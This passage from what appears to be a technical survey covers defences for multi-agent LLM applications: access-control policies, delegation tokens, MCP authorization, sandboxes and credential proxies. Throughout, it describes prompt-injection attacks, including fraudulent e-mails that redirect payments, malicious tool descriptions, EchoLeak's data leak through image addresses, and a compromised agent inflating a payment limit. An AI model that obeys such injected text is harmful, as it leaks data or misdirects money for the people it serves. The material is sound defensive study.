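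Shavit also tested a newer agent, based on GPT-5.2, in live runs. It resisted all 20 attacks without any defence, although it read the injected text every time. Since there were no successful attacks for the audit to prevent, Shavit did not test the audit live. The 93% figure therefore describes an older agent that was easier to mislead, and the same caution applies to Progent's 39.9% and 1.0%.

The pilot does not show that newer agents no longer need limits on which tools they may call. If attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts would all fail about 12% of the time. The attacks were also static, and adaptive attacks can still succeed against a model that resists every static one, as they did against GPT-5 Mini in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

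### Mandatory access control

A rule about one tool's arguments does not depend on how the request reached the agent. The records agent may need to change bank details when an employee has verified the change, but it should refuse when the request came from an e-mail. Mandatory access control, long used in operating systems, can express this difference. Administrators label programs and resources and set rules that the programs cannot override.

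*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents in a system called SEAgent. Each tool's labels show whether it reads, writes or executes, what it acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. Agents and databases also have labels.

As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between them and their tools. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One policy forbids any path from a tool that returns unverified outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. In the accounts-payable application, the fraudulent e-mail would produce this path:

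e-mail tool → mail agent → orchestrator → records agent → bank-details tool

SEAgent would block the last call even though the records agent has permission to make it. This addresses the confused deputy problem, which a separate list of tools for each agent can miss. SEAgent labels whole tools, so it needs less detailed tracking than CaMeL or FIDES, which label individual values. However, the same policy could block a genuine invoice payment, because the application has to read the supplier's e-mail before it pays.

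When the labels were correct, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against SEAgent, whereas 39.14% succeeded against an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues measured utility on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the policies would have blocked. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more.

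The evidence for systems with several agents is more limited. Ji and colleagues showed in a case study that SEAgent could stop an untrusted search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door. They did not enforce the policies when they measured how well groups of agents completed tasks, because the benchmark only simulated its tools.

SEAgent also allows any call that no policy covers, whereas Progent refuses it. SEAgent's default reduces needless refusals, but it leaves a company unprotected on any dangerous path that its policies overlook.

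### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Before writing any policies, a designer can find many dangerous combinations of tools by checking what an agent's tools can do together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Text from an attacker can make an agent with all three capabilities fetch the data and send it out. An e-mail reader, a customer database and a tool for fetching web pages may each pass a security review, but an agent that has all three can leak the database. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this attack.

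The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can miss other kinds of harm. For example, an attacker who changes a supplier's bank details can steal money without receiving any confidential data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

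- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The accounts-payable application needs all three because it reads supplier e-mail, uses vendor records and makes payments.

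Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, includes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. An agent with A and C could read a malicious public comment and post the attacker's text on the company's website. An agent with B and C could delete records by mistake. An agent with A and B could give an employee a false summary, which the employee might act on.

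Counting properties by session and by agent also leaves gaps. An agent could read a false account number in one session and pay into that account in the next, as in Girrens and Wang's invoice example. In the accounts-payable application, the mail agent could have property A, the records agent B and the payment agent C. Each agent would pass the rule on its own, but the fraudulent e-mail could still affect a payment through the messages the agents send each other. A company should therefore count the properties of the whole application, including anything it stores.

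Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that relying on human interaction shifts the burden to users, which it considers a known failure. It calls the Rule of Two a good starting point and recommends mapping each workflow to find its particular threats. Both tests also leave out how much power an agent has, so an agent that can pay one supplier up to €100 gets the same result as one that can empty the company's account. The tests work best as a quick way to identify applications that need closer review.

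### Registries and changes to tools

All these limits depend on the company knowing what its tools do. A tool registry is a catalogue of approved tools that can record each tool's supplier, description, parameters and permitted users. Uppala's proxy uses such a registry to select which tools an agent may see, so if somebody has filed a payment tool under analytics, the proxy will offer it to the analytics agent.

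An agent's model reads suppliers' descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a malicious supplier can write a description that makes a harmful tool look like the right choice or hides a prompt injection. Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They thought that even a person would struggle to identify these tools without knowing which ones to trust. A registry can provide that information. Shi and colleagues also found that rules written with additional human insight could reduce the attack success rate to zero.

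A false tool description could also corrupt the permissions. Progent and Shavit's audit both show the tool catalogue to the model that writes the policy or plan, and treat the catalogue as trustworthy. A malicious description might therefore cause that model to permit the attacker's tool. Uppala also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, as do Ji and colleagues. A scanner such as MCP-Scan can inspect descriptions for known problems, but the company still has to decide which suppliers to trust.

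Approval should cover only the version of a tool that somebody reviewed, because the supplier may later change the description, add a parameter or alter the code. The registry can store a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's definition. If the hash changes, the proxy hides the tool until somebody reviews the new definition.

The fingerprint will not reveal a change to the code on the supplier's server if the tool's definition stays the same. A company can prevent such changes by running a fixed version of the tool on its own servers, but it then has to install security updates itself. If only the supplier can run the tool, the company can limit the data that agents pass to it.

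Reviewers also need to check whether a tool's permissions are still appropriate after the tool changes. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and exempted 44 from the audit because they only read the user's own data. If an update let one of these tools send that data elsewhere, the agent could leak it without triggering a check. None of these studies tested tools that changed after approval, so they don't measure how well such reviews work.

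## Agent identity and the delegation of authority

A rule that lets the payment agent pay supplier V-203 is useful only if the payment service can identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf. In the accounts-payable application, the payment service can identify neither because the agents share a service account.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

The developers could have each agent log in as the clerk who started the task. The agent would then hold all the clerk's permissions, including those unrelated to invoices. The logs would show the clerk making every payment, and the company could not shut out a faulty agent without also locking out the clerk.

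Giving the agent its own identity avoids these problems, but does not mean that a particular request is allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may do what it asks. The paper treats the user, the company that operates the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools as separate parties because their authority can differ. For example, a clerk may ask for a payment that company policy forbids, and the company may install a tool that the clerk is not allowed to use.

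By the time the clerk's request to pay invoice 1047 reaches the payment service, it should establish:

- who is acting (the payment agent);
- for whom (the clerk);
- for what task (paying invoice 1047);
- within what limits (one payment to V-203 of up to €1,200, within five minutes).

### One payment, from clerk to payment service

Programs usually carry this evidence in a token, a piece of signed data that they present with each request. The company's authorization server issues the tokens.

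1. The clerk logs in and asks the application to pay the invoice. The authorization server gives the orchestrator a token that identifies the clerk and covers this task.
2. The orchestrator assigns the payment to the payment agent. The authorization server checks both agents' identities and exchanges the orchestrator's token for a narrower one that only the payment agent can use.
3. The payment agent sends the narrower token to the payment service, along with proof that it holds the matching key.
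4. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time, the key and the limits. If everything is in order, it makes the payment and logs the whole chain.

In simplified form, the payment agent's token contains:

```
on behalf of:  clerk
acting:        payment agent, for the orchestrator
valid at:      payment service
permits:       one payment to V-203, up to €1,200, for invoice 1047
expires:       in five minutes
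usable with:   the payment agent's key
```

The exchange in step 2 can use OAuth, a family of standards for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. OAuth token exchange can record every party in the delegation chain and restrict who may act for whom. But *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain does not narrow the authority being delegated. The authorization server can issue a narrower token at each step, but the standard does not define how much narrower.

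Agents can prove their identities with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, or workloads. The infrastructure checks a program when it starts, gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity, and renews that identity automatically, so developers don't have to store a permanent password in the agent's code. The identity shows which program is running, but not whether an e-mail has misled the model inside it.

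An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. Two OAuth extensions, DPoP and mutual TLS, tie a token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps private. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the key. These extensions do not stop an attacker who controls the agent's model, because the agent will use its own key to make the attacker's call.

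### Tokens that can only be narrowed

With token exchange, an agent must request each narrower token from the authorization server. A macaroon, a form of Hardy's capability, is a token its holder can narrow without contacting the server.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code. Suppose the payment service creates a macaroon with a secret key K, and the orchestrator adds two conditions before passing it on:

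- s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier is V-203")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount is at most €1,200")

The payment agent receives the token number, both conditions and the last code, s₂. It can add a third condition by using s₂ as the next key. It cannot remove the amount limit without s₁, which it never received and cannot calculate. The payment service has K, so it can recompute the codes and detect a missing or altered condition.

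The orchestrator still has the wider version of the macaroon and could hand that over, by mistake or because an e-mail misled it. A macaroon prevents a recipient from widening its authority but does not make the giver narrow that authority first. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, unless one of its conditions ties it to a key.

### Working out a sub-agent's scope

*Bounded Agents* has the infrastructure calculate each agent's scope, so narrowing does not depend on the orchestrator's judgement. Each agent has an administrative grant, which is the most its role ever allows. When a parent delegates a task to a child, the child receives only what lies within both its own grant and the parent's current scope:

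S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S(role of child)

Here ⊓ means that the permitted resources, action types and classes of data are the intersections of the two sets, while the forbidden combinations of actions are the union. For the invoice, the calculation might look like this:

| | Orchestrator's scope for this task | Payment agent's administrative grant | Payment agent's scope for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
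| Actions | Read invoice, read vendor record, pay | Read vendor record, pay, cancel payment | Read vendor record, pay |
| Suppliers | V-203 | V-203, V-871 | V-203 |
| Forbidden in one session | Change bank details and pay | Read vendor record and send outside e-mail | Both combinations |

The payment agent cannot cancel a payment, because the orchestrator did not have that permission to delegate. It also cannot read the invoice, because its own grant does not include permission to do so.

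*Bounded Agents* proves that the resources an agent can affect never increase from parent to child, but they may not decrease either. If the administrator gives every agent the same broad grant and the orchestrator starts with all of it, the intersection removes nothing. The rule also requires the orchestrator to hold every permission its sub-agents need, so an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can do more damage than one who takes over the payment agent.

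To enforce a limit on total spending, the payment service or a gateway has to keep a running total. If the orchestrator gave each of two sub-agents a token for €1,200, neither token would exceed the original limit, but together they would permit €2,400.

### What common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether developers get any of this by default in *Delegation Without Trust*. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap.

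One paper sets out eight requirements for delegating authority to agents: a chain of authority traceable to a person, authority that narrows at each delegation, tokens tied to their holder, short token lifetimes, key rotation, quick revocation, a tamper-evident log, and enforcement outside the model. It then checks three frameworks for building agents and MCP's authorization specification against them, using the versions available in August 2026.

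| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP authorization | Read the specification | Some, mostly in part |

LangGraph allowed the scripted agent to call tools outside its task. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Developers can add the missing controls, so the finding describes the defaults rather than what a careful company would deploy. The ratings for MCP are less certain because the paper's two tables are inconsistent about its support for key rotation, revocation and audit logs.

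Dantuluri and Sundi also built an authorization broker, a program that issues a narrower, holder-bound token at each step and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. When all agents shared one bearer credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in the task it had received, 1.5 on average.

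Both numbers follow from the test's design. A credential that gives access to everything can reach all 8,100 actions the researchers created, and a working broker allows only the actions in the token. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasize the size of the reduction less than the fact that the broker's figure does not grow with the environment. The test does not show how narrowly a real orchestrator would define a sub-agent's task, which determines how much damage is possible in practice.

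The broker also rejected 200,000 forged or altered tokens and withstood 11 direct attacks on its design. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the protection against theft is only as good as the system that issues those identities. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, a far smaller burden for a company than running the identity system and the broker. None of these tests involved a language model, and VotalAI has not released the broker's code.

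### A valid signature on a changed limit

When agents hand tasks to one another over A2A, the last agent in the chain can check its immediate caller's signature, but the authority for the request came from someone earlier in the chain. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a small system to test whether the last agent could check both the signature and the authority. In their simulated health-insurance claim, a client starts the request, a patient agent sets out what it authorises, a hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides on the reimbursement.

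Each agent signs its own requests with a private key. A separate record travels along the whole chain. It contains the path, an expiry time, a single-use number and a fingerprint of the authorised details, such as the beneficiary and the maximum amount. An HMAC protects this record, using a secret key shared by all the components that create or check it.

The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, changed amounts, replayed requests and an unauthorised extra agent in the chain. The fifteenth attack added permission to approve the reimbursement when the patient agent delegated to the hospital agent. The path check accepted it because it checked only the participants' names and order, not their permissions. Donno and colleagues tested this check in isolation, so an outsider without the secret key might not be able to exploit the flaw in the complete system.

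In another experiment, the hospital agent itself was malicious. It had its own signing key and the shared HMAC key because it needed both for its legitimate work. It raised the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the fingerprint and the HMAC, and signed a new request. The request passed every check, and the insurance agent accepted it.

The cryptography worked, but it did not prove that the limit was the one the patient agent had originally set. The hospital agent's signature proved only that the hospital agent had sent the request. The HMAC proved only that somebody with the shared key had produced the record, and the hospital agent had that key. In the accounts-payable application, an orchestrator with such a key could raise the clerk's €1,200 limit in the same way.

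The payment service needs evidence of the limit in a form that the intermediate agents cannot recreate. One option is to keep the original issuer's signature on the limit throughout the chain. A macaroon also works, because the agents never receive the key K. Donno and colleagues mention both options but tested neither.

The full set of checks added about 5 milliseconds to a typical request, excluding network delays, and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes. That overhead is small for an invoice payment. But the prototype used a fixed chain of four known participants and lost its record of used single-use numbers whenever it restarted, so a company would need more durable storage to prevent replays.

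### Forbidding combinations of permitted actions

A token can limit each action correctly and still permit a harmful combination, such as reading vendor records and then e-mailing them to an outsider. *Bounded Agents* addresses this with a system that records the types of action all agents in a chain perform during a session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination.

A system can record an agent's actions and refuse any call that would complete a forbidden pair. This prevents all harmful outcomes if each one requires at least one forbidden pair and the system checks calls one at a time. Some attacks avoid the forbidden pairs by adding a step, such as copying data to an intermediate file before sending it. The system can also forbid longer sequences to stop these attacks.

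The evaluation assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. In 609 AgentDojo cases, the software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the environment and tool | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data, such as a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

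The combination rules accounted for most of the improvement in the first row. The other two rows improved mainly because the system also compares each call with a task description written before the session starts. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task.

The defence reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the banking environment, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with approval. In a comparison on AgentDojo, Progent also stopped every attack and preserved slightly more utility. The extra rules may be more useful in systems with several agents, but AgentDojo has only one.

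The list of banned pairs of actions has to be complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair removed, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Whoever starts a session can also lift the ban on a pair if the task needs both actions, as may often happen in an accounts-payable application.

Like the Rule of Two, the record covers only one session. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges this gap, and in its tests an attack split across two sessions succeeded.

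### A separate token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) reduces the authority an agent holds at any moment by issuing a new token for each proposed tool call. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the policy engine refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted content. That last check would stop the payment agent from using an account number found only in a supplier's e-mail.

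A parent agent can delegate its token to a child in the same session. The child's token keeps the same action a and resource r, while the number of calls b, the expiry time e and the remaining depth of delegation d must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The depth falls at every step, so no chain can continue indefinitely. But the resource stays the same, so an orchestrator with a token for paying any supplier cannot narrow it to V-203. The policy engine has to issue a suitably narrow token at the start.

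The table shows how AgentCap performed with two OpenAI models.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |

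Some of the remaining attacks only changed what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used arguments the policy did not protect, or values from fields it failed to label as untrusted.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies using the descriptions of the legitimate tasks, so a company whose clerks make unexpected requests would probably see more refusals. Each result comes from a single run. The benchmarks did not test delegation. The evidence for it is a few scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

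### What MCP and the IETF drafts settle

MCP's rules mainly cover the connection between one client and one server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other services. A vendor-records server that receives a clerk's token therefore cannot forward it to the payment service, which needs a separate token.

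Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the same machine as the agent are supposed to take their credentials from their environment instead. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

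The specification uses bearer tokens and has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. Permissions also tend to grow within a session. If a call fails because the token lacks a permission, the client is supposed to request a new token with that permission and all those it requested earlier. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but an agent that needed write access once may keep it for the rest of a long task.

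The current version of MCP dates from July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes six changes to authorization. Some make it harder to confuse one authorization server with another. For example, a client must not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server. Others clarify how clients renew and extend their access. Tabata notes that none of the changes introduces a fundamentally new concept, which should make adoption easier for companies that already run OAuth.

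The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, is working on agent identity more generally. In the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and other companies, propose applying OAuth and existing workload identity standards instead of inventing new protocols. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, an article by the security vendor SecureW2 about the March version, the draft calls permanent API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and gives each agent exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identity.

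An IETF working group has adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, which is not a standard and can still change. Work on delegation through several agents is at an earlier stage. The draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), which has an author at Alibaba, proposes combining several OAuth extensions to support it. A company that needs to narrow permissions at every delegation step today has to choose and connect the extensions itself, and the result may not work with its suppliers' agents.

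### Misuse within the granted scope

No token can stop an agent from misusing the authority it was properly given. The payment agent's token permits a payment of up to €1,200 to V-203, so the agent could pay €1,200 on an invoice for €1,150, or pay an invoice that the company is disputing. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm rather than data theft still succeeded against the system in *Bounded Agents*, because each needed only one action and that action was within the agent's scope.

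Patil (2026) tried to close this gap with *SentinelAgent*, which checks purpose as well as permission. Delegation can only narrow a token's permissions, and a language-processing model checks whether each delegated task contradicts the user's original request. An off-the-shelf model recognised only 1.7% of malicious tasks. Training it on 190 examples of government work raised this to 88.3%. But the purpose check caught only 3 of 23 attacks when Patil disguised them with careful paraphrasing. The permission limits held throughout, because ordinary code can compare two sets of permissions exactly, though it cannot reliably judge what a sentence is meant to achieve.

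## Isolating code, networks, credentials and customer data

A narrow token limits what an agent can do through the payment service, but not what the agent's programs can do on the computer where they run. Suppose the mail agent writes short programs to extract figures from invoices that arrive as spreadsheets. A malicious invoice could lead it to write a program that reads stored passwords, changes other files or sends data to an outside server, without calling any of the tools the company has restricted. Isolation limits the damage by cutting the program off from files, networks and secrets it does not need.

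### Four kinds of sandbox

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices.

| Sandbox | What it separates | What it shares with the host | Start-up time and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | One program and the programs it starts, which can reach only approved files and network addresses | The kernel and usually the installed software | Starts almost immediately and works with existing files, but somebody has to write the rules |
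| Container | A group of programs, with their own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | Starts quickly, but developers have to build and update a package of software for it |
| MicroVM | A small virtual computer with its own kernel and few virtual devices | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Usually starts more slowly than a container and needs hardware support for virtualisation |
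| Full virtual machine | A complete virtual computer with its own operating system | The hardware and the hypervisor | Usually the slowest to start, and the company has another operating system to maintain |

A serious flaw in a shared kernel can expose the whole host, which is the main reason to use a virtual machine despite its overhead. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel where possible. The virtual machine's start-up delay matters little for a task that lasts several minutes, but the total delay becomes significant if the application creates a new environment for every invoice.

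Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a process sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sandbox uses sandboxing features of Linux and macOS to stop the agent's commands from changing files outside the current directory, and it sends all internet traffic through a proxy. On Linux, users must first install two packages, one to restrict file access and one to relay network traffic.

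A sandbox's settings matter as much as its type. A full virtual machine gives little protection if the company connects it to the shared finance drive and leaves its internet access open. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can alter the project's code.

### Why a harness is not a sandbox

A harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but as NVIDIA explains, it can't see or control what the program does once started. For example, the harness can check the name and arguments of the mail agent's command to run a spreadsheet converter, but the converter may then start a second program that the harness would have blocked if the agent had called it directly.

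The operating system handles every request to open a file or connect to a network, whichever program makes it. A sandbox enforced by the operating system therefore covers the converter, the second program and anything else they start. The harness's checks are still useful because, unlike the operating system's, they can take the task into account, for example to tell the right invoice from the wrong one.

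A harness can also weaken the protections inside the model. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding-agent harnesses and found that all of them could give content from a tool the authority of a user.

### Three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code. It bases this judgment on its own experience and gives no test results.

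The first control blocks network connections except to approved destinations. This prevents a harmful program from sending out data or giving an attacker remote access. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which DNS servers a program can use, since it can hide data in the domain names it looks up.

The second blocks writes outside the workspace, the folder that holds the agent's current task. Other programs run or rely on files elsewhere on the computer, so a malicious change to one of those files could keep working after the task ends, with more permissions than the sandbox allows.

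The third blocks writes to configuration files, including those inside the workspace. These files can determine which tools a harness starts, which commands it runs automatically and which instructions the agent receives. An attacker who changed them could affect later sessions or, if the files belong to a shared project, the computers of colleagues who copy it. Only a person editing the files directly should be able to change them, and the agent should not be able to ask for permission to do so.

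For most other actions outside the workspace, NVIDIA allows case-by-case approval. Approving one network connection should not authorise later ones. However, the company should list routine exceptions in advance, because people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them.

The file and network controls depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could leak any sensitive file it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape its sandbox and gain network access.

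NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not make this mandatory. A company that keeps payroll or customer files on the same machine has good reason to require it, since data may leave by a route the network rules don't cover.

### What counts as network egress

A list of approved destinations can easily become too broad. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says software installation is a common weak point because agents need packages and companies approve the public sites that distribute them. He recommends that companies keep an internal copy of those packages instead, which also lets them review new releases before agents install them.

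Even a request that only fetches a page can carry data out in its web address. Thakker does not think network controls can solve this problem. Approving a site where anyone can publish means trusting the platform without being able to vouch for its users.

The EchoLeak vulnerability showed that an assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, in which an outsider sent an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's software automatically requested the image, which sent the data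 to the attacker.

The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier, its filter for outside links and its list of sites from which images could load. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could forward requests to other sites. When a company approves a destination, it therefore also has to check where that destination can forward data.

According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Aim reported the problem in early 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers were affected, so EchoLeak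 is evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, not that data was stolen.

The accounts-payable application could have the same weakness. Even if its agents have no internet access, the clerk may read their summaries in a browser that loads images from any address the model writes. Those image requests can carry data to outside servers. The application can display summaries as plain text, or load images only from a company server that does not forward requests. It should also remove links to unapproved sites, because a link can carry data in the same way if the clerk clicks it.

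Microsoft (2025) recommends blocking such channels with fixed rules, which work even when a classifier misses the injection. It took this approach after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another leak through images, then blocked related routes, including some untrusted links. Tool calls are harder to cover with fixed rules because they can also leak data through side channels like those that affect CaMeL.

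Some requests from hosted agents never cross the company's own network. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, a malicious e-mail caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send data from a connected Gmail account to an outside site. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that monitoring on the company's computers might not have recorded the request, because it came from the provider's servers. OpenAI fixed the problem that August. A company that uses a hosted agent therefore needs to know which outside connections the provider allows and logs.

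### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent cannot leak a password it never receives. A credential proxy makes this possible by holding the secret and adding it to approved requests. For a payment, it might work as follows:

1. The payment agent sends the proxy a request to pay supplier V-203, without a password or key.
2. The proxy verifies the agent's identity and checks that it may make this request to this service.
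3. The proxy obtains a short-lived credential for the call, attaches it and forwards the request.
4. The payment service carries out the payment, and the proxy returns the result without the credential.

Thakker treats how long a credential lasts and whether the agent holds it as separate questions. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful, while a proxy holds the credential so that the agent can't leak it. Some older services accept only a permanent key, and for those he sees a proxy as the only way to keep the key out of the agent.

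A proxy becomes a new confused deputy if it skips the permission check in step 2 and attaches the right credential to any request from the company's agents. For example, a fraudulent e-mail could lead the mail agent to request a change of bank details. The mail agent has no credential for the vendor database, but the proxy attaches one, and the database accepts the change. The proxy has then used a privilege that the e-mail's sender lacks, as in Gallo's definition.

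Help Net Security's interview covers several other mistakes. A proxy that uses one shared credential for every agent recreates the problem of the shared service account. Forwarding the caller's token to other services gives attackers more places to steal it. Storing the secrets on the same machine as the agent only moves them. Thakker advises giving the proxy the same controls as an agent, including least privilege and a list of allowed destinations, because the proxy holds the combined authority of all the agents that use it.

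### Separating applications with IsolateGPT

Isolation can also keep one part of an application from reading another part's data. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built IsolateGPT, an assistant that runs each outside app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and passes messages between them.

Suppose a user wants to e-mail a file from a cloud drive. The hub starts the e-mail app, which requests the hub's help to retrieve the file. The hub supplies the required message format, asks the user for permission and passes the request to the drive app. The file returns by the same route, again with the user's permission. Ordinary code carries the messages, so an injection cannot change their route. If the e-mail app requests something outside the hub's original plan, the permission prompt includes a warning.

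Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or steal data. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time against a version of the assistant without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission request, always with a warning. An attack could succeed only if the user approved the request, and the test did not measure how often users would approve.

The separation also prevented an accidental leak in one case, where a user gave medical details to a health app and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the assistant told the travel app about the user's heart condition, as the app's description included a vague request for personal information. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When the user refused, the travel app had to ask for the details it needed, which was less convenient.

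On the tests that used apps, the two versions gave correct final answers equally often. The isolated version was slower, especially when a request needed several apps.

| Type of request | Requests tested | Time without isolation | Time with isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps working separately | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
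| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the delay was under 30% for 75.73% of requests. That figure depends heavily on the mix of requests, since 62 of the 103 used one app or none. The accounts-payable application combines e-mail, vendor records and payments, so the last two rows are a better guide to its likely delay. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the requests. The delay and the cost might both fall in regular use, because the test started every spoke from scratch and the researchers had not optimised the system. The timings exclude the time people take to answer permission requests.

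IsolateGPT is not designed to protect an app from malicious content that the app reads. A fraudulent e-mail could still take over the e-mail app and misuse anything within that app's spoke. The message format helps only where it restricts what one app can request from another, and even a correctly formatted amount may be false.

### Why relevance is not permission to read

Companies often store several customers' documents in one search system and share the same models among them, because separate copies are expensive. With 20 customers and three models, sharing means running three models instead of 60. But a shared search system can expose one customer's documents to another, because it ranks documents by how well they match a query, and the best match may belong to someone else. For example, a supplier asking about late-payment terms might receive a passage from a competitor's contract.

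Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the missing condition formally. For a query q from user u, a system should return only the documents d in the collection D that satisfy

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit.

Here θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Raising θ makes the results more relevant but does not enforce the second condition.

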